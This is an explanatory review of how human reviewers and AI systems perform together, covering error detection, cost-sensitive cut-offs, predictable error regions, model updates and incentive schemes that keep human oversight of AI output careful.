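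How well people catch an AI's mistakes depends on the AI as well as on the person. In face recognition, a false positive is a match between photos of two different people. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (2026) reports that human reviewers, even untrained ones, caught many of these errors. But their detection rate fell by more than half at the strictest setting, where the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of different people. A likely reason is that only very similar faces pass such a strict test. Reviewers also caught a larger share of the false positives from some algorithms than from others with comparable error rates. So two AIs with the same number of misses and false alarms can differ in how well they work with a person.

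Frequent false alarms may also make people careless. About three quarters of the people X flags are sick (60 of 79), but only a third of those Y flags are (95 of 285). A doctor who finds nothing wrong in two out of three checks may start to rush them. If missing a sick person is as bad as doing 50 checks, the doctor would have to overlook at least 31 of the 95 sick people Y flags, and none of those X flags, to erase Y's advantage. If a miss is only as bad as 10 checks, Y's lead shrinks to 144 checks, and overlooking 15 people would erase it.

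*Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who checks AI drafts while other tasks wait. As in the accept-or-solve model, checking is worthwhile only if the risk of error is above a threshold, but here the burden of checking is the delay to other work. Above the threshold, the reviewer should spend more time on riskier drafts. In the screening example, the burden of each of Y's 285 checks could be up to 6.4 times that of each of X's 79 before X became the better choice, so moderate delays would not change the choice.

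Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for cockpits and power plant control rooms, where an automatic alarm prompts a human operator to investigate. Designers usually chose the setting that gave the best detection and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that a different setting works best for the alarm and operator together, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account. This setting may produce more or fewer alarms than the usual one, depending on how busy the operator is.

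### Cut-offs and cost-sensitive learning

X and Y could be the same model with different cut-offs. Many classifiers estimate the probability that a case is positive and flag it if the probability is above a cut-off. A strict cut-off gives few false alarms and many misses, as with X, and a loose one gives the reverse, as with Y. If X and Y are the same model, someone can get the lower cost by changing the cut-off instead of building a less accurate AI, and the accuracy figure was misleading because it described the model at only one cut-off.

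Cost-sensitive learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with errors of unequal cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for choosing a cut-off, which is to predict whichever class has the lower expected cost, even if the other class is more likely. In the screening example, the expected cost of leaving a person unflagged is 50 times their probability of being sick, and the cost of flagging them is 1, so the clinic should flag anyone with at least a 2% chance of having the disease. A classifier that maximises accuracy uses a cut-off of 50%, flagging only people who are more likely to be sick than healthy.

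The right cut-off can differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 transaction if the chance of fraud is above about 3.8%, but a $50 transaction only if the chance is above about 23%.

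An imperfect checker also changes the cut-off. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes to the cost of the review. Suppose the clinic's doctor is right 90% of the time on sick and healthy people alike, and treating a healthy person costs 10. Checking someone with a 10% chance of being sick then has an expected cost of 2.4, which is 1 for the doctor's time plus 1.4 for possible mistakes. That is still less than the expected cost of 5 for leaving the person unflagged, but the cut-off rises from 2% to about 4.3%. The paper also shows that if the doctor has time for only a limited number of checks, the clinic should choose the people for whom a check saves the most, so each extra check saves no more than the one before.

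Depending on the model and the data, the developer may only need to move the cut-off or may also have to retrain the model. A model's ROC curve plots the share of positives it finds against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. Maloof (2003), in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, compared moving the cut-off with two ways of changing the training, and found that all three gave classifiers on the same ROC curve in the one domain he tested. Elkan similarly argued that changing the balance of positive and negative training examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommended training on the data as they are and then applying the costs to the model's probabilities.

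Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz (2006) found in *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers* that retraining a linear classifier with a different cost ratio sometimes works better than moving its cut-off. Moving the cut-off shifts the straight boundary without turning it, while retraining can also change its angle. They compared the two approaches on 11 datasets, using 1,000 cost ratios for each. On eight datasets, choosing among retrained classifiers gave significantly lower costs at between 4% and 26% of the ratios. On the other three, it made no significant difference.

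Bach and colleagues also found that when one kind of error costs much more than the other, developers should usually train with a less extreme cost ratio than the true one. Training minimises a smooth approximation of the cost, because the true cost is hard to optimise directly, and the approximation is least reliable at extreme ratios. So even if a developer knows exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, training with that ratio may not produce the classifier with the lowest cost.

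In screening, a less accurate AI often seems better because of the choice of cut-off. A fair comparison of two products sets each one's cut-off to suit how serious each kind of mistake is for the team. Buyers can't do this if the vendor fixes the cut-off and shows them only flags. Even with suitable cut-offs, accuracy isn't a reliable guide to the better product, since one model can be better at a strict cut-off and another at a loose one.

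The usual methods of cost-sensitive learning, which often give more weight in training to examples where mistakes do more harm, don't apply directly to the accept-or-solve model. Bansal and colleagues point out that in their setting the harm from an error depends on whether the user accepts the answer. The user's decision depends on the model's confidence, which is known only after training. They considered alternating between training and reweighting, but their initial analysis suggested that the process would tend to oscillate.

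### The cost of disagreements

In many hospitals, the expert decides every case before seeing the AI's advice, so an AI's miss does damage only if it leads the expert to drop a correct finding. But each piece of advice that contradicts the expert takes time to resolve, whether or not it is right. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) account for this by measuring team loss as the losses from wrong final decisions, with false positives and false negatives weighted separately, plus a fixed penalty for each disagreement.

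When an AI and an expert disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the AI is right in 55 out of 100 disagreements and the expert accepts half of its advice, whether or not it is correct. On average, this corrects 27.5 errors and introduces 22.5, a net gain of five correct decisions. If resolving ten disagreements is as bad as making one wrong decision, resolving all 100 is as bad as making ten, and the expert would have been better off without the advice. The AI would have to be right in more than 60% of the disagreements to be worth consulting. An AI that stays silent unless its advice is likely enough to be right may therefore be a better adviser than one that comments on every case.

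Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with simulated experts on data about heart disease, loan applications and employees leaving their jobs. They based the rules for when an expert accepts advice on earlier studies of people. In one heart disease setting, the expert was right 83% of the time and a standard model 78%. Receiving the standard model's advice on every case made the expert's results worse, even with no penalty for disagreements. A model of the same type, trained for this expert and able to withhold advice, improved the results or at least did no harm. Standard models could also reduce the value of the expert's work even when they were more accurate than the expert.

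## Errors that users can predict

A user can also decide which answers to check without a flag or a confidence score, by learning what kinds of case the AI gets wrong. A clerk who notices that the program misfiles handwritten invoices can file those by hand and accept every other suggestion. Which suggestions the clerk accepts depends on the clerk's mental model of the program's errors, so an AI that is wrong more often can be the better adviser if its errors are easier to predict.

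### Team utility with a learned error region

Bansal and colleagues (2019) treat the error region as a function that labels each case as right or wrong for the AI, and the mental model as the user's own version of it, limited to the features that the user sees. The user solves the cases they expect the AI to get wrong and accepts the rest, which leaves room for two kinds of mismatch:

- A missed error is a case that the AI gets wrong and the user accepts.
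- A needless check is a case that the AI gets right and the user solves anyway.

Let e be the share of all cases that the AI gets wrong, m the share that are missed errors and n the share that are needless checks. The user solves a share e − m + n of the cases. Accepting a right answer is worth 1, and a solved case is worth less than that by k = λ + (1 + β)(1 − a), which is the effort plus the expected loss from the user's own mistakes. This gives:

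team utility = 1 − (1 + β)m − k(e − m + n)

Each needless check lowers the team's expected utility by k. Each missed error lowers it by 1 + β − k, because the team loses 1 + β but avoids the k it would have lost if the user had solved the case. If β = 4, λ = 0.5 and the user is always right (a = 1), then k = 0.5 and a missed error lowers expected utility by 4.5, as much as nine needless checks.

### A 90% AI against a 95% AI

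Suppose that β = 4, λ = 0.5 and a = 1, as before, and that neither of two AIs gives a useful confidence score. AI 1 is right on 95% of cases, and no feature that the user can see distinguishes the cases it gets wrong. AI 2 is right on 90% of cases, and the 10% it gets wrong form a group that the user can recognise, such as handwritten invoices.

The acceptance threshold is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9. Every answer from AI 1 has a 95% chance of being right, so the user accepts them all, and team utility is 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75. With AI 2, the user solves the handwritten invoices and accepts the rest, and team utility is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Over 1,000 invoices, the user of AI 1 lets 50 errors through, while the user of AI 2 solves 100 invoices and lets no errors through.

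AI 2's advantage depends on how many of its errors the user spots. If the user spots a share q of them and accepts the rest, team utility is 0.5 + 0.45q, so AI 2 is better when q is above about 0.56. A user who spots none gets 0.50, the same as from doing everything by hand. The formula also applies when only some of the errors follow a pattern. If six in ten of AI 2's errors were on handwritten invoices and the rest were scattered, a user who knew the pattern perfectly would get 0.77, only slightly more than with AI 1.

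Users can also learn the wrong pattern. Suppose AI 2 fails only on handwritten invoices from foreign suppliers, which make up a tenth of all invoices. A clerk who checks every handwritten invoice, a fifth of the total, needlessly checks a tenth of all invoices and gets 0.90. A clerk who has noticed only the failures on German invoices, which are half of the failures, gets 0.725 and would do better with AI 1. Bansal and colleagues call the first clerk's mental model over-generalised and the second's over-fitted. With these payoffs, over-generalising is much safer, since the clerk could needlessly check up to 40% of all invoices before AI 1 became the better choice.

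The user must also be able to solve the cases that AI 2 gets wrong. If the clerk struggles with handwritten invoices too, AI 2's lead shrinks, and it disappears when the clerk reads fewer than 60% of them correctly.

### What makes an error region learnable

Bansal and colleagues identify two properties of an AI's error region, and one of the task, that should affect how well people learn where the AI fails.

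**Parsimony** means that a short description covers the region. "Older patients with high blood pressure" joins two conditions. "Older patients with high blood pressure, or younger patients with low blood pressure" has two parts with two conditions each, and a doctor has to discover each part separately. Adding a condition to one part lengthens the description but also shrinks the region.

**Determinism** means that the AI always fails on the same kind of case. If it gets 30% of handwritten invoices right, a clerk who sees a few right answers may trust it on all of them. The payoffs change little when errors are less deterministic. In the example above, the user should check any group of cases on which the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time. If AI 2's errors all fall in a group where it fails 70% of the time, that group makes up about 14% of the cases, and a user who checks all of it gets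 a payoff of 0.93, compared with 0.95 when the errors are deterministic. Less deterministic errors are therefore a problem mainly because they are harder to learn.

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a real model's error region may be fuzzy. Developers often prefer smooth, simple models that get some borderline cases wrong, because these models usually do better on new data. The outcome may be partly random. The user and the AI may also have access to different features, so cases that look identical to the user can differ for the model. In a hospital, for example, a doctor may know that a patient isn't taking their medication, while the system may have newer test results.

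**Dimensionality** is the number of features that define each case. If every case has three yes-or-no features, there are 12 possible error regions defined by two conditions. With ten features there are 180, and the user has to work out in which one the AI actually fails. More features may make the AI more accurate, so Bansal and colleagues advise developers to weigh the accuracy that each feature adds against the harm it does to users' mental models.

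They also suggest that a tiny loss of accuracy is often worth accepting for an error region that is easier to predict. Their experiments don't show how often, because they generated the error regions from formulas instead of taking them from trained models. They note that the properties can conflict, since a simpler region may be fuzzier.

People's earlier expectations also matter. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment (how well an AI's failures match what its users already expect) from clarity (how certain users are about what it can do). People know that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at language, and they rely on it without hesitation. Users should need fewer examples to learn failures that match their expectations, while surprising failures require more experience or have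 to be very noticeable. In their experiment with 577 people, errors on easy tasks did not reduce reliance significantly more than errors on hard ones, but the experiment did not vary how easily people could learn the pattern of errors.

### Users who cannot tell some cases apart

A pattern of errors helps only if the user can see the features that define it. Greenwood and colleagues built their model of delegation around this limit. In the model, the user hands over a case without reviewing the result, and a category is a set of cases that look the same to the user. The AI also has access to only some of the features, so it has its own categories. For example, the user of a shopping agent knows how urgently she needs an item, and the agent has information on how the item's price compares with the market.

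Each case has a correct action, which is a number such as the highest price worth paying, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the action taken. The user compares the agent's average loss in each of her categories with her own, and hands over the categories in which the agent's is lower. If P(C) is the share of cases in category C, then:

team loss = sum over all categories C of P(C) × min(user's loss in C, agent's loss in C)

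The paper works through an example with four categories for the user and four for the agent. Here we read the numbers as prices in dollars, and all 16 combinations are equally likely.

| What the user sees | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The user knows only the row, so her best choice is the row's average. She is always right in row 3 and has an average loss of 272 in each of the other rows. An agent trained on all cases chooses the average of each column (14, 12, 40 and 10). Its average loss is between 70 and 78 in rows 1, 2 and 4, but 590 in row 3. She therefore decides row 3 herself and leaves the other rows to the agent, and the team's average loss is 54.5.

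The designer can reduce the team loss to 5.3 by leaving row 3 out of the training data, which changes the column averages to 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0. Working alone on all 16 cases, this second agent has a higher loss than the first (268 versus 202), but it is a far better delegate. The high prices in row 3 had pulled the first agent's choices away from the right answers in the rows where the user relied on it.

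The paper's central result extends this to any delegation problem of the same kind. The designer can find the best agent just by finding the best set of user categories for it to "retain". The designer trains the agent only on cases in those categories, and the agent "yields" the others to the user. If the set is the best one, a rational user will hand over exactly the retained categories. Categories in which the correct action hardly varies are good ones to yield, since the user does well there without help.

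Finding that set makes the design problem computationally hard. A user who sees five yes-or-no features has 32 categories, and these can form more than four billion sets. No efficient method works for every problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Efficient methods exist for two broad classes of problem. In the first, the correct action is the sum of a part that depends on what the user sees and a part that depends on what the agent sees, and the two vary independently. In the second, the user or the agent sees only a few features that the other doesn't.

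There is no limit to how much the ordinary agent can lose. Suppose there are two user categories (rows) and two agent categories (columns), and the correct actions are 0 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 100 in the second. An agent trained on everything chooses about 50 in the second column, far from both 1 and 100, and the team loss is about 613. An agent trained only on the second row is always right there, the user handles the first row herself, and the team loss is 0.125. Replacing the 100 with a larger number widens the gap.

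A company may prefer an agent that people use as often as possible. In the two-by-two setting, Greenwood and colleagues found many cases in which a designer could get the user to hand over both categories, although the team would do better if she kept one. In most of these cases, the team did worse with the agent that maximises use than the ordinary agent would do alone. So a high adoption rate is not good evidence that an agent suits its users.

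The model assumes that users know, perhaps from experience or from other users, which categories the agent handles better than they do. This corresponds to q = 1 in the example of the two AIs. A user who doesn't know may hand over row 3, on which the second agent's loss is 1,049.

### Updates that introduce new errors

Users' knowledge of an AI's errors can become outdated when a developer replaces the AI. Suppose the user of AI 2 has learned to check handwritten invoices, and an update fixes all of the AI's errors on those invoices but introduces errors on 5% of all cases, all among invoices the user has learned to trust. Standalone accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. But until the user notices the change, they keep checking handwritten invoices unnecessarily and accept all of the new errors, so team utility falls from 0.95 to 0.70.

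If the new errors also follow a simple pattern, the user can learn it, and team utility then rises to 0.975. Until the user learns it, the update lowers utility by 0.25 per case, and afterwards it raises utility by only 0.025 per case, so it takes ten later cases to make up for each case handled with the old mental model. If the new errors are scattered, the user can't learn them, and team utility never gets above 0.75. An update that fixed half of the old errors and added no new ones would have the same 95% accuracy and never leave the user worse off.

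*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* and its longer companion paper, both from 2019, measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the new version has kept every right answer. The authors found that the score can be surprisingly low even when a developer only trains the same kind of classifier on more data. Their remedy is to train the new model to minimise its usual loss plus a penalty, which is w times its loss on the cases that the old version got right. A larger w prevents more new errors but can reduce accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user. In one of its tests, picking the best version of the penalty for each user improved the trade-off by about 13% on average, but results varied widely between users and some versions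 made it worse.

The compatibility score is flawed for teams of this kind because it counts every lost answer equally, even though a new error does no harm if the user was going to check that case anyway. In the example, the harmful update scores 85/90, or 94%. That is the lowest score any 95% accurate update of AI 2 could get, though it sounds reassuring. A more useful score would count only the cases that the user accepts.

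Updates to language models routinely introduce new errors. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured the negative flip rate (1 minus the compatibility score) for small open-weight models. Five updates within the same model family raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but on a set of 164 programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 that the old version had solved. Sheng and Lu generated only one answer per problem from each version, so some of these failures may be chance differences on problems that both versions solve about equally often.

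If new errors occurred only in the cases the old version found hardest, a careful user would already distrust those answers. This was partly true for multiple-choice questions. On one large set, the old version was less confident in a flipped answer than in a kept one 74% to 84% of the time. On the programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, close to chance. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three examples they discuss, by 1.8 points, because the old version also got some answers wrong that the new one had right.

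Compatibility can also depend on how people use the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 lost 4.8% of the judgements the older model got right with one prompt, and 11.5% with a more detailed, rubric-based one. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6%. An update may therefore affect a user who has learned where the model fails with one prompt much less than a colleague who uses a different prompt.

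### Learning the region or repairing it

Users need feedback to learn an error region. In the 2019 model, the user sees the payoff after every decision and corrects the mental model accordingly. Elsewhere, feedback may come late or never. A clerk will hear about a payment to the wrong supplier, but may never hear about a stationery bill entered in the wrong column. A user who starts out accepting everything from AI 2 gets 0.50 per case, compared with 0.75 with AI 1, so AI 2 is the better choice only if the user learns fast enough or keeps the job long enough to make up the difference.

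Accurate AIs give users fewer chances to learn when the AI makes mistakes. Someone who handles 20 cases a day sees two errors a day from AI 2, but only one a week from an AI that is right 99% of the time. The kinds of case may also change during that week. A firm that takes on new suppliers will get types of invoice that nobody has seen the program handle, and the clerk's mental model may be wrong about them even though the program is the same.

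The comparison between AI 1 and AI 2 is also open to the objection that if a user can describe the cases on which an AI fails, the developer may be able to fix them. On a yes-or-no question, an AI that was always wrong about a recognisable group would become always right if the developer reversed its answers for that group. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) turns this into a general method. Outsiders submit a group of cases together with a model that does better on it. If the improvement holds up on separate test data, this shows that the old model was not the best possible one, and the developer uses the submitted model for that group and the old one elsewhere. Overall error falls, and the method is designed so that later fixes can't noticeably undo earlier ones.

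A partial repair may not help the team, however. If a new model gets half of the handwritten invoices right, AI 2's standalone accuracy rises to 95%. The user should still check those invoices, because accepting the AI's answers on them is worthwhile only if at least 90% are right, so team utility stays at 0.95. If the improvement leads the user to stop checking, team utility drops to 0.75, the same as with AI 1. A repair that made the AI 95% accurate on handwritten invoices would raise team utility to 0.975 with no checking.

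Some regions can't be repaired in this way. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that their method fails if the training data contain too few cases from the group or lack the features that would predict the right answer. If a group's error stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, this suggests that the developer needs better data. Users may also depend on a vendor that won't change the model. The case for a less accurate but predictable AI is therefore strongest where the user knows something that the developer can't easily put into the data, as when the clerk has heard that a supplier changed its name.

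## When a better AI makes people check less

A user who follows the acceptance threshold checks less as the AI improves, and the team gains, because the user skips only the checks that are no longer worth the effort. This assumes the user knows how accurate the AI is and weighs effort and mistakes as the team would. If either assumption fails, the user may check so much less that the team does worse with the better AI. Economists and computer scientists have built several models of how this can happen.

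### Why an employer might want a weaker AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation in which an AI and an employee both look for the best option, such as the best applicant for a job. The AI fails to find it with probability e. The employee finds one with probability x, and a higher x takes more effort. The employee has to choose x before anyone knows whether the AI will succeed. The organisation takes the AI's choice if the AI succeeds, and otherwise takes the employee's choice, if there is one.

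The employee may not want quite what the organisation wants. A hiring manager might favour applicants of a particular race or gender, for example. Let v be the value to the organisation of the employee's favourite option, when its own favourite is worth 1. Then:

organisation's payoff = (1 − e) + e × x × v

The employee's work matters only when the AI fails, so a better AI gives them less reason to try. Athey and colleagues call this falling asleep at the wheel, and an experiment with recruiters has since tested whether people do it. In Athey and colleagues' example, succeeding with probability x takes effort that lowers the employee's payoff by x²/2, and their favourite option is worth 1 to them. The employee then chooses x = e, where e is the probability that the AI fails, so they succeed half of the time if the AI fails half of the time.

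| AI's failure rate (e) | Employee's success rate (x) | Organisation's payoff if v = 1 | Organisation's payoff if v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no AI) | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When v = 1, the employee and the organisation want the same option, yet any imperfect AI leaves the organisation worse off than having no AI. When v = 0.8, the organisation gains from an AI only if the AI fails less than a quarter of the time.

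In general, the organisation prefers a slightly worse AI when:

v × e × (rise in x per unit rise in e) > 1 − v × x

The right side is the benefit from each extra decision the better AI gets right, which is less than 1 because the employee might have handled that decision well anyway. The left side is the loss from the employee trying less hard on decisions where the AI still fails. The organisation therefore always prefers the better AI if the employee's choices are worth little to it, or if the employee's effort barely responds to the AI.

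The example is extreme because the employee would always succeed without an AI. If they would succeed only 60% of the time (x = 0.6e) and v = 1, an AI that succeeds on more than a third of decisions is better than no AI. If they would succeed half the time or less, every improvement in the AI helps the organisation.

The organisation's payoff also leaves out the cost of the employee's effort, which team utility includes. With v = 1, cutting the failure rate from 100% to 50% lowers the organisation's payoff from 1 to 0.75, but it also lowers the cost of effort from 0.5 to 0.125. If the payoff and the cost count equally, team utility rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The team can still lose if the employee has too little at stake. If the employee's reward and cost of effort were both half as large, the employee would make the same choices, but this cut in the failure rate would lower team utility from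 0.75 to 0.69.

An organisation can also get more effort by giving the employee the final say, because the employee can then choose their own favourite option whenever they find it. Athey and colleagues found that the organisation might choose a biased AI for this arrangement. If the AI recommends options that the employee dislikes, the employee has a stronger reason to find a better one. This "antagonistic" AI is worthwhile only if the bias bothers the employee much more than it harms the organisation.

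### The cost of keeping people vigilant

An employer could instead try to pay people to check more carefully, but it usually can't see how carefully a clerk read an invoice, so it has to pay for correct results. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that getting careful checking this way becomes more expensive as the AI's errors become rarer, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox.

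Suppose that an AI is wrong on a share e of cases and a careful check catches a share q of its errors. Checking raises the chance of a correct result by e × q, so a bonus for each correct result motivates the clerk only if:

bonus ≥ clerk's cost of a check / (e × q)

If a check takes $1 worth of effort and catches every error, the bonus has to be $10 with a 90% accurate AI and $100 with a 99% accurate one. The firm pays it on every correct invoice, even though most would have been correct without the check.

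A firm can also save the money and accept the AI's errors. The table compares the two choices when each uncaught error costs the firm $400.

| AI's accuracy | Bonus per invoice to get it checked | Cost of errors per invoice without checks | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10 | $40 | Checks, $10 |
| 95% | $20 | $20 | Either, $20 |
| 97.5% | $40 | $10 | No checks, $10 |
| 99% | $100 | $4 | No checks, $4 |

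With these figures, the firm does better with the 90% AI than with any AI between 90% and 97.5% accurate. If an uncaught error cost $40,000, the 90% AI would be better than any more accurate AI up to 99.975%. The comparison leaves out the work of correcting errors, and that work limits how unreliable an AI the firm would want. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, lists three possible responses: limiting or delaying the use of advanced AI, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI.

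The clerk receives the bonus, so it isn't a loss to the team. The team loses when the firm gives up on checks. With the 97.5% AI, the firm accepts $10 of errors per invoice, which $1 of effort per invoice would have prevented.

The argument also requires a lower limit on pay. If the firm could fine the clerk $100 for every error, the clerk would check the 99% AI's answers carefully, and a clerk who caught every error would never pay the fine. Yin, Su and Li (2026) rule out such fines in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* by assuming that pay can't be negative. This assumption is realistic for most jobs, especially since even careful people miss some errors.

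Yin and colleagues proved that the problem affects more than simple bonuses. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results and workers are risk-neutral, the average payment needed to keep up a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/e, where e is the AI's error rate. For any rule that depends only on which results are correct, such as a bonus for reaching an overall accuracy target, the payment must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/e. This is a much weaker limit, because when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/e becomes 100 times as large while its logarithm only triples.

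### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in a random share of the AI's suggestions, on cases where the firm already knows the answer, and pay the worker a bonus for each planted error they correct. If the firm plants errors on 5% of invoices and pays $20 for each correction, a careful check earns the clerk $1 on average, however accurate the AI is. With a 99% accurate AI, this costs the firm about $1 per invoice instead of $100.

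An ordinary spot check on cases with known answers doesn't solve the problem, because the AI is right on most of them and a careless worker usually passes. The bonus has to depend on cases where the AI is wrong. In effect, the firm makes the AI less accurate on purpose, but only where a missed error does no harm.

The planted errors must look like real ones, because a worker who can recognise them will check only those. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. A firm that can't alter the AI's answers could add cases the AI is known to get wrong, but this changes the mix of cases. The clerk also spends some time on invoices the firm has already settled.

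Paying people to work harder has other drawbacks. When Holstein and colleagues rewarded independent work in an experiment, team performance improved but people completed fewer tasks.

Bastani and Cachon's research also supports using an AI with predictable weaknesses, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This could save money on bonuses. Suppose a 99% accurate AI makes all its errors on a recognisable 5% of invoices. It is wrong on 20% of those, so by the bonus formula $5 is enough to get them checked. The firm pays the bonus only on that group, an average of $0.25 per invoice across all invoices, and can leave the others unchecked.

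### When people overestimate the AI

In the models above, people know exactly how good the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when they don't. In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours to spend on projects. Each project takes a set-up time t0, after which the AI attempts it and the worker reviews the result for a time t. The AI fails with probability exp(−k), where k measures its capability, and the worker fails to correct a failure with probability exp(−t). A project therefore succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−k − t), and the number of successes per hour is:

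output = [1 − exp(−k − t)] / (t + t0)

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. A worker who knows k should choose the review time t that satisfies t + t0 + 1 = exp(k + t), and should skip review once k reaches ln(1 + t0). Qi and Wang proved that output rises with k when the worker follows this rule.

The table uses a set-up time of one hour and compares this worker with one who believes that k is twice its true value.

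| k | AI's accuracy alone | Review time, accurate belief | Output, accurate belief | Review time, overestimate | Output, overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.15 | 0.318 | 1.15 | 0.318 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.334 | 0.85 | 0.331 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.85 | 0.351 | 0.53 | 0.338 |
| 0.347 | 29% | 0.61 | 0.382 | 0 | 0.293 |
| 0.693 | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The second worker's output peaks when k is about 0.2 and falls below its level without an AI by about k = 0.31. At the lowest point, the worker believes the AI is right half the time and stops reviewing, but the AI is right only 29% of the time. In 100 hours without an AI, this worker would complete 47 projects and get 32 right. With the AI, they take on 100 projects and get 29 right. As k rises further, output recovers because the worker has no review time left to cut.

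Qi and Wang proved that output always falls over some range of k if the worker overestimates k by enough, and that it can fall below its level without an AI. With a one-hour set-up time, this happens only if the worker believes k is more than about 1.8 times its true value.

When people underestimate the AI, output still rises with k, but more slowly. At k = 0.347, a worker who believes k is half its true value produces 0.376, just below the best possible 0.382, while the overestimate lowers output far more. At k = 0.693, underestimating lowers output more than overestimating does, because the worker keeps reviewing when they would stop if they believed the true value or a higher one.

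A failed project in this model wastes only the time spent on it, so the mistake penalty β is zero. This is why even a well-informed worker stops reviewing an AI that is right only half the time. In work where failures do damage, overestimating the AI would be more harmful. At the lowest point in the table, 71 of the worker's 100 projects fail, compared with 15 of 47 without an AI.

Experience may not correct these beliefs. Qi and Wang note that an AI's performance varies from task to task, that new versions arrive often, and that people may find out whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. They also point to reports that some firms judge employees by how much they use AI, which rewards overestimating it.

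The firm can lose more than the drop in the worker's output, because it pays for the AI on every project and a more capable AI costs more. A worker who reviews less takes on more projects, so the firm's AI bill grows while output falls. Even a worker with accurate beliefs about the AI reviews less than the firm would like, since the worker doesn't pay that bill. Slightly underestimating the AI partly offsets this, so correcting an underestimate can lower profit, while correcting an overestimate raises profit. Charging workers for part of the AI's cost also makes them review more, but if the charge is too high they stop using the AI.

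### When the worker has less at stake

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) showed in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that a better AI can harm an institution even if the worker knows the AI's accuracy and reasons correctly. The worker can do the task by hand, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or put some effort into checking it and redo the task if they find an error. The worker chooses whatever is best for them, but the institution gains more from a success and loses more from a failure than the worker does.

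In the paper's example, a success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and 14 to the institution's, and a failure subtracts 6 and 12. Each unit of effort the worker spends subtracts 1 from the worker's payoff and 0.3 from the institution's. Working by hand, the worker is right 75% of the time. Suppose the worker is poor at finding the AI's errors and needs one unit of effort to do the task by hand. Then doing it by hand gives the worker an average of 3.5 and the institution 7.2.

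If the AI is 65% accurate, accepting its answers unchecked would give the worker a payoff of 3.1, so they work by hand. If the institution replaces it with a 70% accurate AI, that payoff rises to 3.8. The worker switches to accepting answers unchecked, and the institution's payoff falls to 6.2.

For this worker, the choice is the same as in the accept-or-solve model, and the acceptance threshold a − λ/(1 + β) explains the loss. The worker and the institution have different values of λ and β, so they have different thresholds. Dividing each side's payoffs by the value of a success gives:

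| | Checking cost (λ) | Mistake penalty (β) | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 0.125 | 0.75 | 67.9% |
| Institution | 0.021 | 0.86 | 73.8% |

Between the two thresholds, the worker accepts AI answers that the institution wants them to replace with their own work. The institution's payoff drops from 7.2 to 5.6 as soon as the AI's accuracy passes 67.9%, and doesn't return to 7.2 until accuracy reaches 73.8%. Any AI in this range is worse for the institution than the one that is 65% accurate.

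The switch is sudden because the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks they delegate. If delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is best. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more, delegating only some tasks was best in some cases, but a better AI could still make some workers delegate too much.

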